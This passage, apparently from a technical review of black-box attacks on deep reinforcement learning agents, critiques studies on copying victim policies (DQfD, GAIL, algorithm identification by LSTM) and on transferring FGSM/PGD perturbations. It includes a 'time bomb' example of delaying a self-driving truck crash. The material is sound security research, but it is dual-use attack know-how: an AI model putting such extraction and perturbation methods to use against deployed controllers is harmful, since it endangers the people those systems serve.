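The second experiment drops the assumption that every perturbation succeeds. For each observation in a test episode, Behzadan and Hsu used FGSM with a budget of 0.01 to look for a perturbation that changed the surrogate's action. If they found one, they showed the perturbed observation to the victim and counted a successful transfer if the victim's action changed too. The table gives the number of successful transfers per 500-step episode, averaged over 100 episodes, and their share of all steps in parentheses.

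| Victim | 5,000 transitions | 2,500 transitions | 1,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175.11 (35.0%) | 78.19 (15.6%) | 3.30 (0.7%) |
| A2C | 156.44 (31.3%) | 151.47 (30.3%) | 21.58 (4.3%) |
| PPO2 | 173.94 (34.8%) | 112.96 (22.6%) | 74.71 (14.9%) |

When the number of recorded transitions drops from 5,000 to 1,000, the number of transfers falls by a factor of 53 for DQN, 7 for A2C and 2.3 for PPO2. In Behzadan and Hsu's view, this is because more recordings bring the surrogate's training data closer to the victim's.

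Behzadan and Hsu don't report how many perturbations changed the surrogate's action, so these figures are not transfer rates. The 3.30 for DQN could mean that few perturbations transferred, or that FGSM seldom found one that changed the surrogate's action. The large-margin loss may make such perturbations harder to find, since it pushes the surrogate's two action values apart on the recorded observations.

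Behzadan and Hsu also don't compare their perturbations with random ones of the same size. They don't report whether they turned off action sampling for the A2C and PPO2 victims during the test. If they left it on, some actions would have changed by chance, so it would help to know how often those victims' actions change without a perturbation.

### Why the two experiments disagree about data

A rough surrogate can be good enough for the first experiment, where it only has to rank the two pushes correctly in enough situations for the adversary to topple the pole. The victim always takes the action the adversary chooses, so small errors in the surrogate have little effect. The same surrogate can be nearly useless in the second experiment, where it also has to switch from one push to the other in nearly the same place as the victim. With a budget of 0.01, a surrogate that switches at a slightly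 different pole angle may lead the attacker to perturb observations that the victim still handles correctly.

The perturbations in the second experiment might be too weak to carry out the attack in the first, which toppled the pole by making the victim push the wrong way at most steps. The invented linear policy from the first section pushes right when a weighted sum is above zero, and a perturbation within the budget of 0.01 can change that sum by at most 0.062. In the standard CartPole simulator, one push to the right raises the cart's velocity (weight 0.5) by about 0.2 and lowers the pole's angular velocity (weight 1.5) by about 0.3, which reduces the sum by about 0.35. If the sum started near zero, forcing a second push to the right would take more than five times the budget, and a third would take even more.

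A small perturbation is most likely to change the victim's action when the victim values both actions almost equally, and in CartPole a wrong push usually does little harm then. This could explain how an attack might change 35% of a DQN's actions in an episode that still lasts 500 steps. Behzadan and Hsu may also have only recorded the victim's response to each perturbed observation, without letting it affect the game. They report no drop in return from the FGSM perturbations. Their first experiment shows a large drop when perturbations are assumed to succeed, and their second shows that some real perturbations transfer, but they never ran the complete attack.

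The experiments also don't separate what the surrogate learned from the recordings from what it learned in the replica environment. Even for the largest set of recordings, the 100,000 training steps outnumber the recorded transitions by 20 to 1. Huang and colleagues had already found that perturbations from Atari agents trained without any recordings often transfer, but Behzadan and Hsu didn't include such an agent for comparison. Transfers dropped sharply with fewer recordings, which suggests that the recordings did contribute, but the results don't show how much of the drop is due to differences between individual training runs. Piazza and Behzadan later used DQfD again, as the attack against which they tested a defense, in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)* (2021).

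### Values for a victim under attack

DQfD estimates how much reward an agent can get if it plays well from a given state. An attacker would rather know how much reward the victim will get if the false observations continue, but recordings of an undisturbed victim don't contain that information.

In the black-box setting of *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker trains a substitute policy in the environment without any recordings of the victim. The attacker then perturbs the substitute's observations, records the results, and uses them to estimate how much more damage a perturbation does than is usual in that state. The attacker uses these estimates to train a network that generates perturbations. The estimates are useful against the victim only if the victim reacts to perturbations in much the same way as the substitute.

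*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) learns the values from the victim itself. The attacker feeds the victim perturbed images, observes its actions and rewards, and trains a "shadow" Q-network on this data. A second network learns to generate perturbations that lead to low values. On Cheetah Run, a simulated running task, the attack cut the victim's average return to 1.61 while changing each pixel by at most 8/255. A white-box PGD attack with the same limit left the return at 150.72. SEBA probably did better because its shadow network estimates how a perturbation affects later rewards, while PGD computes each perturbation separately.

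After training, the SEBA attacker can generate perturbations without querying the victim. But training the shadow network took 20 rounds of 5,000 steps, with the victim acting on perturbed images. An attacker who can only watch the victim couldn't collect this data.

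## Model extraction by identifying the training algorithm and imitating the agent

Behzadan and Hsu trained the same kind of surrogate, a DQfD network, whether the victim was a DQN or a policy gradient agent. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that the surrogate should be trained with the victim's algorithm. Their attacker first identifies the algorithm from the victim's actions, then uses it to train a surrogate that imitates the victim.

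Security researchers call this kind of copying model extraction. Chen and colleagues present their attack as the first model extraction attack on a deep reinforcement learning agent, but Behzadan and Hsu had already described the problem in 2019 and pointed out that it closely resembles imitation learning. Chen and colleagues mainly added a different imitation method and a step that identifies the training algorithm.

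The attacker knows the task and can run the victim in its normal environment, watching what it observes and does. The attacker doesn't know the victim's network, training algorithm or action probabilities. In the 2020 version of the paper, the attacker can also put the environment into chosen states, but the version published in 2021 rules this out. In both versions, the attacker needs a copy of the environment to train agents in.

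### Same return or same actions

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) judges a copied classifier by its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the correct answer, and its fidelity, meaning how often it gives the victim's answer, even when that answer is wrong. For agents, Chen and colleagues define accuracy extraction as reaching the victim's return and fidelity extraction as choosing the same actions as the victim.

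Two CartPole agents can both last the full episode while one keeps the cart in the middle and the other lets it drift to the left. Each is an accurate copy of the other because both perform the task well, but not a faithful one because they behave differently. Accuracy and fidelity conflict when the victim is imperfect. If a Pong agent misses every ball in the top corner, a faithful copy has to miss them too, even though this lowers its score.

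Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity as the probability that the copy and the victim give matching outputs on inputs drawn from some distribution. They argue that fidelity matters more to an attacker who wants to compute perturbations, because more perturbations transfer from a copy that shares the victim's errors. When the outputs are actions, fidelity is how often the two choose the same action, which depends on the observations the attacker tests. For perturbation attacks, the paper points to perturbed inputs as the relevant distribution.

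### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues justify their use of imitation learning with a theorem. They count an attack as successful if, for every sequence of states $s_1, \ldots, s_T$,

$$\left|\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i,a_i^*)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i,a_i)\right]\right|\le\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[d(\{a_i^*\},\{a_i\})\right]\le\xi.$$

Here $a_i^*$ are the victim's actions, $a_i$ are the surrogate's, and d is a distance between their action distributions. δ is the tolerance for accuracy, and ξ is the tolerance for fidelity.

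Suppose the attacker has an imitation algorithm that keeps the distance d at or below some ε on every sequence of states. According to the theorem, the resulting surrogate is a successful copy under three conditions:

- The surrogate and the victim come from the same hypothesis class, which is the set of policies that a learner can choose from.
- The steps on which the surrogate and the victim are expected to differ carry less than δ in reward, even if they are the best-paid steps.
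- ξ is no larger than ε.

The last condition is reversed. If the algorithm guarantees a distance of 0.10 and the attacker needs 0.05, the condition holds but the copy isn't close enough. The error has no practical consequences, because Chen and colleagues set the two distances equal but never choose a value for them, and stop the training after 100 iterations instead.

More seriously, the definition scores both policies on the same fixed states. In CartPole, every step earns one point, so any two policies get the same reward on a given sequence of states. If the surrogate differs from the victim on seven of 200 steps, the theorem limits the loss to no more than seven points. But in a real episode, a wrong push changes all the states that follow. In Behzadan and Hsu's first experiment, about seven wrong pushes ended an episode after roughly nine steps.

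The theorem also assumes an algorithm that can already copy the victim on every sequence of states, including those the victim never reaches. Jagielski and colleagues show that copying even a small network this completely can be hard. They construct networks 3k neurons wide whose output is zero except in a tiny part of the input space. An attacker may need about $p^k$ queries to find that part, where p is the number of values each input can take. For 8-bit pixels and a width of 12, that is about 4.3 billion queries. A network trained to play Pong is probably much easier to copy than these worst cases, but nothing in the theorem supports this.

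Chen and colleagues take the first condition to mean that the attacker must use the victim's training algorithm. However, the hypothesis class depends on the network, not on the algorithm that trains it. In their CartPole experiments, four of the five algorithms used the same default of two hidden layers with 64 neurons each, so an agent trained with one could in principle represent the policy of an agent trained with another. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the attacker has to identify the algorithm, and experiments would have to show whether doing so helps.

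### Stage one: naming the training algorithm

The attacker trains its own agents for the same task, called shadow agents, to learn how agents from different algorithms behave. Chen and colleagues used DQN, PPO, A2C and two other actor-critic methods, ACKTR and ACER (which reuses past experience from a replay buffer). For both CartPole and Pong, they kept 50 agents per algorithm that scored above a threshold and recorded 50 action sequences from each agent, for a total of 12,500 sequences per environment.

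Each sequence had 200 actions, which is a whole episode in the version of CartPole used but only a small part of a Pong episode, which can have up to 10,000. Shorter sequences of 50 or 100 actions gave lower accuracy. The classifier, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), received the actions without the observations. An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. After the last action, the classifier assigns a probability to each of the five algorithms. The attacker records the victim's actions, gives them to the LSTM and takes the most probable algorithm, or repeats this over several episodes and takes the most frequent answer.

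On CartPole, the LSTM named the right algorithm for 82.4% of sequences on average, compared with 20% for guessing. An ordinary feedforward network reached 60%, a support vector machine 46.3% and a random forest 44.6%. Chen and colleagues then trained new CartPole victims with changed settings and classified them with the original LSTM:

| Change to the victim | A2C | PPO | ACER | ACKTR | DQN | Average |
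|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 99% | 54% | 82% | 95% | 82.4% |
| Learning rate raised by 50% | 73% | 98% | 58% | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| Learning rate cut by 20% | 86% | 91% | 52% | 91% | 72% | 78.4% |
| Twice the training steps | 71% | 83% | 71% | 87% | 88% | 80% |
| One extra layer | 72% | 65% | 59% | 66% | 96% | 71.6% |

The LSTM misclassified ACER most often, labeling it as A2C in 28% of cases and as ACKTR in 19%. In Pong, it identified ACER correctly 99% of the time but misclassified A2C as ACKTR in 31% of cases. Its average accuracy in Pong was about 89%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the game's six possible actions, since each action carries more information than a choice between two pushes.

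The figures in the first row may be too high. Chen and colleagues randomly split the sequences 8 to 2 into training and test sets. With 50 sequences from each agent, nearly every agent in the test set would also have been in the training set, so the LSTM could have recognized individual agents instead of their algorithms. The rows with changed settings are better evidence because those victims were new. Accuracy stayed close to 80% when the learning rate or the length of training changed. It fell to 71.6% with an extra layer, with the largest drop for PPO, from 99% to 65%. An attacker doesn't know how many layers the victim has, so the last row may be closer to what the attacker should expect.

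Chen and colleagues looked at which actions influenced the LSTM most. In Pong, for example, early "up" moves made it more likely to predict A2C, and early "down" moves made it more likely to predict ACKTR. All the agents came from one code library, OpenAI Baselines, so these patterns could come from the algorithms themselves or from that library's implementations. Testing the LSTM on agents from another library would help show which.

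Taking the most frequent answer over several episodes helps if the LSTM's errors vary from one episode to the next. It doesn't help if the LSTM consistently misclassifies a particular victim, and Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy per victim. If the victim's algorithm isn't one of the five, the LSTM will still output one of them. Training the shadow agents takes a lot of computation, although the attacker can reuse the classifier against other victims that do the same task.

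### Stage two: generative adversarial imitation learning

In the second stage, the attacker trains the surrogate with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Ho and Ermon designed GAIL (*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, 2016) for a learner that has a fixed set of recordings from an expert, receives no rewards and can't ask the expert for more. Behavior cloning also works in this setting, but it fits the expert's action at each step separately.

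GAIL compares whole patterns of behavior. Ho and Ermon describe such a pattern by its occupancy measure,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi),$$

which gives the discounted frequency with which an agent reaches state s and takes action a there. Suppose a clone of a CartPole victim picks the right push in 97% of the recorded states but slowly drifts toward the end of the track. Its occupancy measure will include many positions that the victim never visits, even though its action agreement looks good. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, at least in the states which that policy reaches, so a surrogate with the victim's occupancy measure would act as the victim does in those states.

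The attacker can't compute the victim's occupancy measure from a limited number of recordings, so GAIL trains a second network, the discriminator D, to tell the surrogate's behavior from the victim's. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) writes the objective for states alone. With actions included, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{D}\; -\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log(1-D(s,a))],$$

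where π is the surrogate and π* the victim. D(s,a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the surrogate. Training repeats four steps:

1. The surrogate acts in the environment, and the attacker records its observations and actions.
2. The attacker trains the discriminator to give values near 1 to the surrogate's pairs and near 0 to the victim's.
3. Each of the surrogate's pairs earns a reward of −log D(s,a).
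4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the surrogate to collect more of this reward.

If the discriminator assigns a 90% probability that a pair came from the surrogate, the reward is 0.105. The reward rises to 0.693 at 50% and 2.303 at 10%, so the surrogate learns to act in ways that the discriminator classifies as the victim's. Ideally, the discriminator ends up giving every pair a value of 0.5 because it can no longer tell the two apart. In step 4, the attacker updates the surrogate with the algorithm that the LSTM identified in stage one, such as PPO. The formulas that Chen and colleagues print for this stage mix two conventions and, taken literally, would reward a surrogate for being easy to recognize. This is probably a mistake only in the write-up, since they built on existing GAIL code.

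GAIL needs no further contact with the victim once the attacker has the recordings, but the surrogate has to act in the environment in every round. An attacker with logs from a power grid but no simulator couldn't use it. Chen and colleagues also restart GAIL from scratch whenever the surrogate ends up with a lower return than the victim, so their attacker must measure both returns. In their example, which uses PPO for both victim and surrogate, the first run fell short of the victim's return and the second matched it.

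### How close the copies came

Over 30 repetitions on CartPole, surrogates often reached the victim's return when they used the same algorithm as the victim, but rarely when they used a different one. In one example, a PPO surrogate never matched its victim. This victim is an ACER agent in the text of the 2021 version, but a DQN agent in the figure's legend and in the 2020 version.

A matching return is weak evidence of copying, because any competent CartPole agent reaches the maximum of 200 and the restarts select surrogates by return. The GAIL reward also favors long episodes, since −log D is always positive and every step adds to the total, so a surrogate could learn to balance the pole from this bias alone. PPO can also learn CartPole without any recordings, so it is surprising that the mismatched surrogates did so badly. Their failure may have more to do with how GAIL behaved under these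 settings than with any limit on PPO's ability to represent another algorithm's policy.

The fidelity test is more informative. Chen and colleagues gave the same states to the victim and the surrogate, sampled 100 actions from each, and measured the difference between the resulting distributions p and q by their Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$d_{JS}(p,q)=d_{KL}\left(p\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)+d_{KL}\left(q\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right), \qquad d_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

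The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. For PPO, it was below 0.05 on 97% of states, about as low as between two samples from the victim itself. A DQN surrogate also behaved much like its DQN victim. A shadow agent trained independently with the victim's algorithm often behaved very differently, which shows that GAIL copied something particular to the victim rather than just producing another good player.

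In the introduction to the 2021 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues report the PPO result as "97% of behavior fidelity", which is easy to misread as 97% action agreement. If the victim pushes right 59% of the time in some state and the surrogate 41%, the formula gives a divergence of about 0.047 with base-2 logarithms and less with natural ones. The two agents would count as a close match even though they prefer opposite pushes in the kind of state where small perturbations work best. Chen and colleagues don't describe how they chose the test states and don't mention any perturbed ones, so the result is weak evidence of fidelity in the states that matter to an attacker.

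### Transfer in Pong

Chen and colleagues tested in Pong whether perturbations generated on the surrogates also work against the victims. They used FGSM to generate 1,000 perturbed observations on each surrogate, fed them to the victims and repeated each experiment three times. The table gives the average success rate for each victim (rows) and surrogate algorithm (columns).

| Victim | A2C | PPO | ACER | ACKTR | DQN |
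|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 62 | 13 | 30 | 9.2 | 13 |
| PPO | 12 | 16 | 15 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| ACER | 17 | 8.5 | 62 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| ACKTR | 30 | 22 | 22 | 42 | 15 |
| DQN | 16 | 9.6 | 12 | 5.3 | 24 |

Against every victim, the surrogate trained with the same algorithm did best. The success rate averaged 41% with a matching algorithm and 13% without one, but the gain varied widely. Against the ACER victim, the matching surrogate reached 62% and the next best 17%. Against the PPO victim, the figures were 16% and 15%, a difference that could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues attribute the low rates for PPO to its greater robustness. They cite Huang and colleagues, but that paper came out about five months before the one that introduced PPO.

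These results are for an attacker who has identified the algorithm correctly, and a mistake can sharply lower the success rate. In Pong, the LSTM misclassified A2C as ACKTR 31% of the time, and perturbations from an ACKTR surrogate succeeded against the A2C victim in only 9.2% of cases. Combining the two tables gives an expected success rate of about 45% against A2C, compared with 62% when the algorithm is identified correctly. The 45% is still higher than the 30% expected from always using an ACER surrogate.

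The perturbation budget was 0.15. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, this is about 38 of 255 brightness levels, nearly five times the limit of 8 that Foley and colleagues used. Random noise that large might also change many actions, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it. They also don't define success precisely. Four of the five algorithms produce policies that sample their actions, so some actions might have changed without a perturbation. Pong's six actions produce only three paddle movements, so a changed action may leave the paddle moving the same way. Chen and colleagues report no returns under attack, so it is unclear how many points the victims would have lost because of the perturbations.

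Chen and colleagues compare surrogates extracted from the victim with shadow agents trained by other algorithms. The extracted surrogates use the victim's algorithm and also imitate the victim, while the shadow agents do neither, so the experiment can't separate the two effects on the gain. Chen and colleagues explain the gain by saying that agents with the same algorithm have more similar gradients, but this would apply equally to a shadow agent that used the victim's algorithm and had never seen the victim play. They describe GAIL training only with PPO and DQN and demonstrate it only on CartPole, so it is unclear how they produced the A2C, ACER and ACKTR surrogates for Pong.

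Chen and colleagues compared agents trained by imitation with independently trained ones in the CartPole fidelity test, but didn't repeat the comparison for transfer. Doing so would take little extra work, because stage one already provides 50 Pong agents for each algorithm. They could have attacked a PPO victim with three kinds of PPO surrogate: one that imitated this victim, one that imitated a different PPO agent, and a shadow agent that had learned from the game alone. If the first fooled the victim more often than the shadow agent did, imitation would have helped. If the first also did better than the second, the benefit would have come from imitating this particular victim. A fourth surrogate, trained by another algorithm to imitate the victim, would show whether identifying the victim's algorithm in stage one improves the attack.

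Other results suggest that a matching algorithm isn't always necessary. Behzadan and Hsu's surrogates learned action values, as a DQN does, but with 5,000 recorded transitions, perturbations crafted on them transferred to the PPO2 victim about as often as to the DQN victim. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked policies trained from demonstrations by five imitation learning algorithms, from plain behavior cloning to diffusion policies, and found that perturbations transferred between algorithms. Their victims weren't trained by reinforcement learning, and matching the algorithm might still improve transfer, but the results weaken the claim that an attacker has to know the victim's algorithm.

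### Later extraction methods

Few researchers have followed up on this attack. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from October 2025, still describes extraction attacks on deep reinforcement learning as limited compared with those on supervised models. It lists Chen and colleagues' attack alongside one by Behzadan and Hsu. The survey says Behzadan and Hsu's attack queries the victim repeatedly, but they describe passively observing the victim without interfering with it.

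The survey's third example, *Stealthy Imitation* (2024), removes the need for an environment. The attacker sends inputs to the victim and trains the surrogate on its responses. This would suit an attacker who can reach a controller over an interface but has no simulator of the plant it controls. An attacker with only recordings couldn't use this method, and could use GAIL only with a copy of the environment.

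*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision systems, lists several ways to copy a model that don't depend on observing its behavior, such as reverse engineering the hardware or software, or exploiting timing differences and traces in a processor's cache. Information about the architecture obtained this way would help when the victim has an unexpected extra layer, the case that Chen and colleagues' classifier handled worst.

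*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that builds its models from existing recordings of robots operating safely, without querying the victim. The attacker trains three models: a surrogate policy, a dynamics model that predicts the next observation after a given action, and a constraint model that estimates how close an observation is to violating a safety limit. The attacker uses the dynamics and constraint models to find an action likely to lead toward a violation, then uses the surrogate to compute a perturbation that steers the victim toward that action. Because the attack needs a dangerous action, rather than any wrong action as in Chen and colleagues' Pong test, the attacker must predict what an action will lead to as well as copy the policy.

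## Predicting the victim's next actions with sequence models

Chen and colleagues' attacker needed a copy of the environment to train agents in. Zhao and colleagues' attacker had only recordings of a trained agent and did not know how it had been trained. Like a behavior clone, their surrogate learns from the victim's actions, but its input includes the victim's recent observations and actions as well as the current observation, and it can predict ten actions ahead. They also found that their perturbations reduced the victim's return about as much as random noise did.

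### Why the past can matter

A single Pong screen shows the ball's position but not its direction. Two screens show both, so Atari agents usually receive a stack of recent ones. If the victim's choice depends on the ball's direction, a surrogate that receives only the newest screen can't reproduce that choice, however many recordings the attacker has. The same problem arises whenever an observation leaves out part of the state. For example, one image from a car's front camera doesn't show how fast the vehicles ahead are moving.

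An agent that receives four screens doesn't necessarily use all of them. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, measured this for DQNs on 49 Atari games, using 10,000 recorded games per agent. For the previous step, they estimated the conditional mutual information

$$M_1 = I(A_t; Z_{t-1} \mid X_t),$$

where $X_t$ is the current screen, $A_t$ the action and $Z_{t-1}$ the screen, action and reward one step earlier. $M_1$ is zero if the previous step adds nothing to a prediction made from the current screen. They did the same for older steps and found that the agents' use of memory differed sharply from game to game. The method needs only recordings, so an attacker could use it to decide how much history to give a surrogate, but 10,000 games is a lot to record.

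In CartPole, the observation includes the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity. A standard DQN chooses its push from only the four values in the current observation, so an attacker with enough data could copy it without using past observations.

### The network and its training

Zhao and colleagues write the surrogate as

$$A_t^f = f(A_{t-1}, S_{t-1}, s_t),$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the sequence of past actions, $S_{t-1}$ the sequence of past observations, $s_t$ the current observation and $A_t^f$ the predicted actions, starting with the current one. They call it a sequence-to-sequence model, a type of network that researchers developed for translating sentences.

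A separate part of the network, called a head, processes each input. The heads for past actions and past observations contain LSTM layers, the kind of network that Chen and colleagues used to identify training algorithms. The head for the current observation has no LSTM because it handles only one time step. In the Atari versions, both observation heads begin with convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image.

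Each head condenses its input into a vector. The network makes one copy of each vector for every action it predicts, adds the vectors from the three heads, and passes the sums through a final layer that outputs the actions. This description seems incomplete, because ten identical copies passed separately through the same layer would give the same action ten times. Some part of the network must treat the ten positions differently.

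Predicting the victim's next ten actions differs from cloning its policy because the later actions depend on screens that don't exist yet. The surrogate therefore also has to learn, at least implicitly, how the game will develop.

Zhao and colleagues recorded 500 episodes with the victim's random exploration turned off, then trained on 90% of the data and used the rest for evaluation. If each CartPole episode lasted 200 steps, they recorded 100,000 steps, 20 times as many as in Behzadan and Hsu's largest set.

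To choose the length of the history, they trained a separate network for every length from 0 to 50 steps, each for five passes through the data, which is 1% of the full 500. They kept the length with the highest accuracy on the held-back data and trained that network in full. The 51 short runs took 255 passes in total, about half as many as the final training.

The table shows the lengths they chose and the resulting accuracy.

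| Game | Actions predicted | History (steps) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 | 50 | 93% |
| CartPole | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 1 | 10 | 86% |
| Space Invaders | 10 | 5 | 82% |
| Pong | 1 | 2 | 97% |
| Pong | 10 | 10 | 97% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the two-step history that the Pong agent needs only recent observations. But the search selected ten steps for the network that predicts ten actions in the same game, while in Space Invaders it selected the shorter history for the longer prediction. In CartPole, where the victim needs no history, it selected the longest one available. The lengths may reflect what helps a network early in training more than what the victim uses. After five passes, a CartPole network may have learned the pattern of left and right pushes but not yet the rule that produces it.

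### What the accuracy figures leave open

All six figures are for DQN victims. Zhao and colleagues write in their introduction that accuracy exceeded 80% with three training algorithms, but they give no separate figures for the other two, A2C and Rainbow (an extended version of DQN). They also don't specify whether a ten-action prediction counts as correct only if all ten actions are right. They probably used a looser criterion, because if errors were independent, getting all ten right 83% of the time would require about 98% accuracy on each action, and the one-action CartPole network reached only 93%.

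These figures are hard to judge without knowing how well a trivial rule would do, such as always guessing the victim's most common action or guessing that it will repeat its previous one. The attacker could compute both scores from the recordings in a few lines of code, but Zhao and colleagues report neither.

In CartPole, always guessing the victim's more common push would score only a little over 50%, because a victim that pushed much more often to one side would drive the cart off the track. Guessing that the victim will repeat its last push might do even worse, since one push often overshoots and needs an opposite push to correct it. Guessing the opposite of the last push could therefore score well, though probably not 93%.

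The Atari figures may be less impressive than they look. If the Space Invaders agent held each action for eight steps on average, always predicting the previous action would be right 87.5% of the time, compared with the network's 86%. In Pong, the network could reach 97% on the held-back data largely from memory if many of the recorded games were nearly identical. This is possible because Atari games contain little randomness, and a victim that doesn't explore always responds to the same screens in the same way. Zhao and colleagues reset the random seed for each episode but don't describe how much the games differed.

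The previous-action rule also matters because a network can learn it by accident. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. In their example of a driver waiting at a red light, a clone that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only once in the recording, when the light turns green, but on the road it would never start driving. In six simulated robot tasks, they gave clones two consecutive observations and tested how well a second network could predict each clone's next action from its past ones. Every clone was more predictable than the expert it had learned from. For a walking robot, the error in predicting the clone's actions was about a fifth of the error in predicting the expert's. One clone fell over because its right knee kept repeating its earlier movements.

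A high score on held-out recordings doesn't rule this out. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) trained Pong clones with and without a symbol on the screen that showed the previous action. The clones that saw the symbol had lower error on held-out recordings but earned less reward when they played. The paper also cites a driving experiment in which a clone given the car's past positions predicted better than one without them but had nearly twice as many collisions.

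Zhao and colleagues' surrogate receives the previous actions directly. An attacker needs the surrogate's gradient with respect to the current observation, the only input the attacker can change, but doesn't need the surrogate to play well. If the surrogate relies mostly on past actions, this gradient is very small. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it would still take a full-sized step, but in a direction that has little to do with the victim, and the perturbation would be close to random noise. Repeating the attack after removing past actions from the surrogate's input would test for this, but the paper includes no such experiment.

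Wen and colleagues' remedy might help such an attacker, because it needs only recordings. While the clone trains, a second network learns to predict the previous action from the clone's internal representation. The clone learns to remove the information that makes this prediction possible, unless it also needs that information to predict the next action.

### Perturbing only the newest observation

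The attacker first watches until the history is full. From then on, at each step, the surrogate predicts the victim's action from the recorded history and the current observation. The attacker computes a perturbation $\delta_t$ with FGSM or PGD and adds it only to the current observation, so the victim acts on

$$\hat{S}_t = (s_t + \delta_t, s_{t-1}, \ldots, s_{t-n}).$$

The attacker uses the recorded observations and actions unchanged in the calculation, and repeats the process with the next observation at the next step. If the victim stacks screens itself, a perturbed screen stays in its memory for a few more steps. After four consecutive steps of attack, all four screens in the stack carry perturbations, each computed for a different step.

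The attacker tries to make the victim take any action other than the predicted one. When the network predicts ten actions, the attacker picks one at random and tries to change it.

Zhao and colleagues tested DQN, A2C and Rainbow victims and compared FGSM and PGD with Gaussian noise, which shifts each input by a random amount. They matched the attacks by their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A norm of 0.8 was enough to make the agent fail in Pong, while attacks in Space Invaders needed at least 4.0. If the changes were spread evenly over one 84-by-84 screen, these norms would shift each pixel by about 2 and 12 brightness levels out of 255.

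Matching perturbations by L2 norm slightly favors Gaussian noise over FGSM. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the same amount. Gaussian noise with the same norm changes most pixels by less, but on a screen of 7,056 pixels its largest change is typically almost four times the FGSM step. Most other papers limit the change to each pixel, which would force an attacker to cap those large changes or scale the noise down.

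### More changed actions, but about the same return

In CartPole, FGSM and PGD changed the victims' actions more often than noise of the same size, for all three training algorithms. The attacks therefore benefited from what the surrogate had learned about the victims. Zhao and colleagues plot this comparison only for CartPole, so it is unclear how large the advantage was in the Atari games.

The victims' returns fell by about the same amount under all three attacks. The paper's abstract says the computed perturbations "often outperform random Gaussian noise only marginally", but its conclusion says they don't outperform it at reducing scores. The peer-reviewed version that Zhao and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2020 keeps the milder wording in its abstract, but drops a sentence that called the lack of a comparison with random noise a serious methodological deficiency in earlier work.

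It is hard to tell from the results which wording is right. The plots show averages over 20 runs, with error bars of one standard deviation, and the runs varied widely, partly because an agent far from danger is harder to defeat. These bars show the spread of single runs, but the uncertainty in an average of 20 is less than a quarter as large, so the bars could overlap even if there were a small but real difference. The paper reports no statistical test. CartPole also leaves less room for a difference, because with a history of 50 steps, the victim collects about 50 points before the attack begins.

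A small advantage over noise is not surprising in CartPole, which has only four inputs. But in Atari games a well-aimed perturbation should be far more effective than noise, as it was when Kos and Song computed perturbations from the agent's own weights. This suggests that much of the advantage disappears when the gradient comes from a surrogate, at least from this one. Zhao and colleagues also describe earlier researchers' attacks as only marginally better than noise, but they report no test of those attacks.

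They observed that the attacks became less effective as an episode went on, and they attribute this to the surrogate's training data, which included no examples of the victim recovering from mistakes. The recordings show an undisturbed victim, so once the attack has led it into unfamiliar states, the surrogate predicts its actions less reliably, and the next perturbation is less likely to work. The same accumulation of errors makes behavior clones drift away from their experts. The attacker also has difficulty choosing the most harmful wrong action, because the recordings contain hardly any wrong actions.

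The explanation is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and didn't test it. They could have measured the surrogate's accuracy during attacked episodes, or added recordings of a victim recovering from random disturbances and checked whether the attack improved. The explanation also doesn't fully account for the CartPole results. If the surrogate's perturbations still changed more actions than noise did, the extra changes must have done little damage. They may have come mostly when the victim valued pushing left and pushing right almost equally.

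### One perturbation, a later action

Zhao and colleagues used the ten-action surrogate for a second attack, which they call a time bomb. The attacker perturbs only one observation to change the victim's action several steps later. In their example, an attacker wants a self-driving truck full of explosive fuel to crash in five seconds, so that the attacker has time to get away first.

The surrogate learned from recordings of a DQN, and its perturbations were used against A2C and Rainbow agents in Space Invaders and Pong. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3, which is 76 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The success rate is how often the action at the chosen later step changed, averaged over 20 runs. The attack worked better against A2C than against Rainbow, and better in Space Invaders than in Pong. With a limit above 0.7, enough to turn a mid-gray pixel black or white,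 it succeeded more than 70% of the time for every agent and game.

Zhao and colleagues present the timing as the only advantage of computed perturbations over noise. But they mention no noise baseline in the captions or discussion of these results. A baseline matters more here than in the first experiment because any perturbation that changes the victim's next move also changes the course of the game, so later actions will often differ too.

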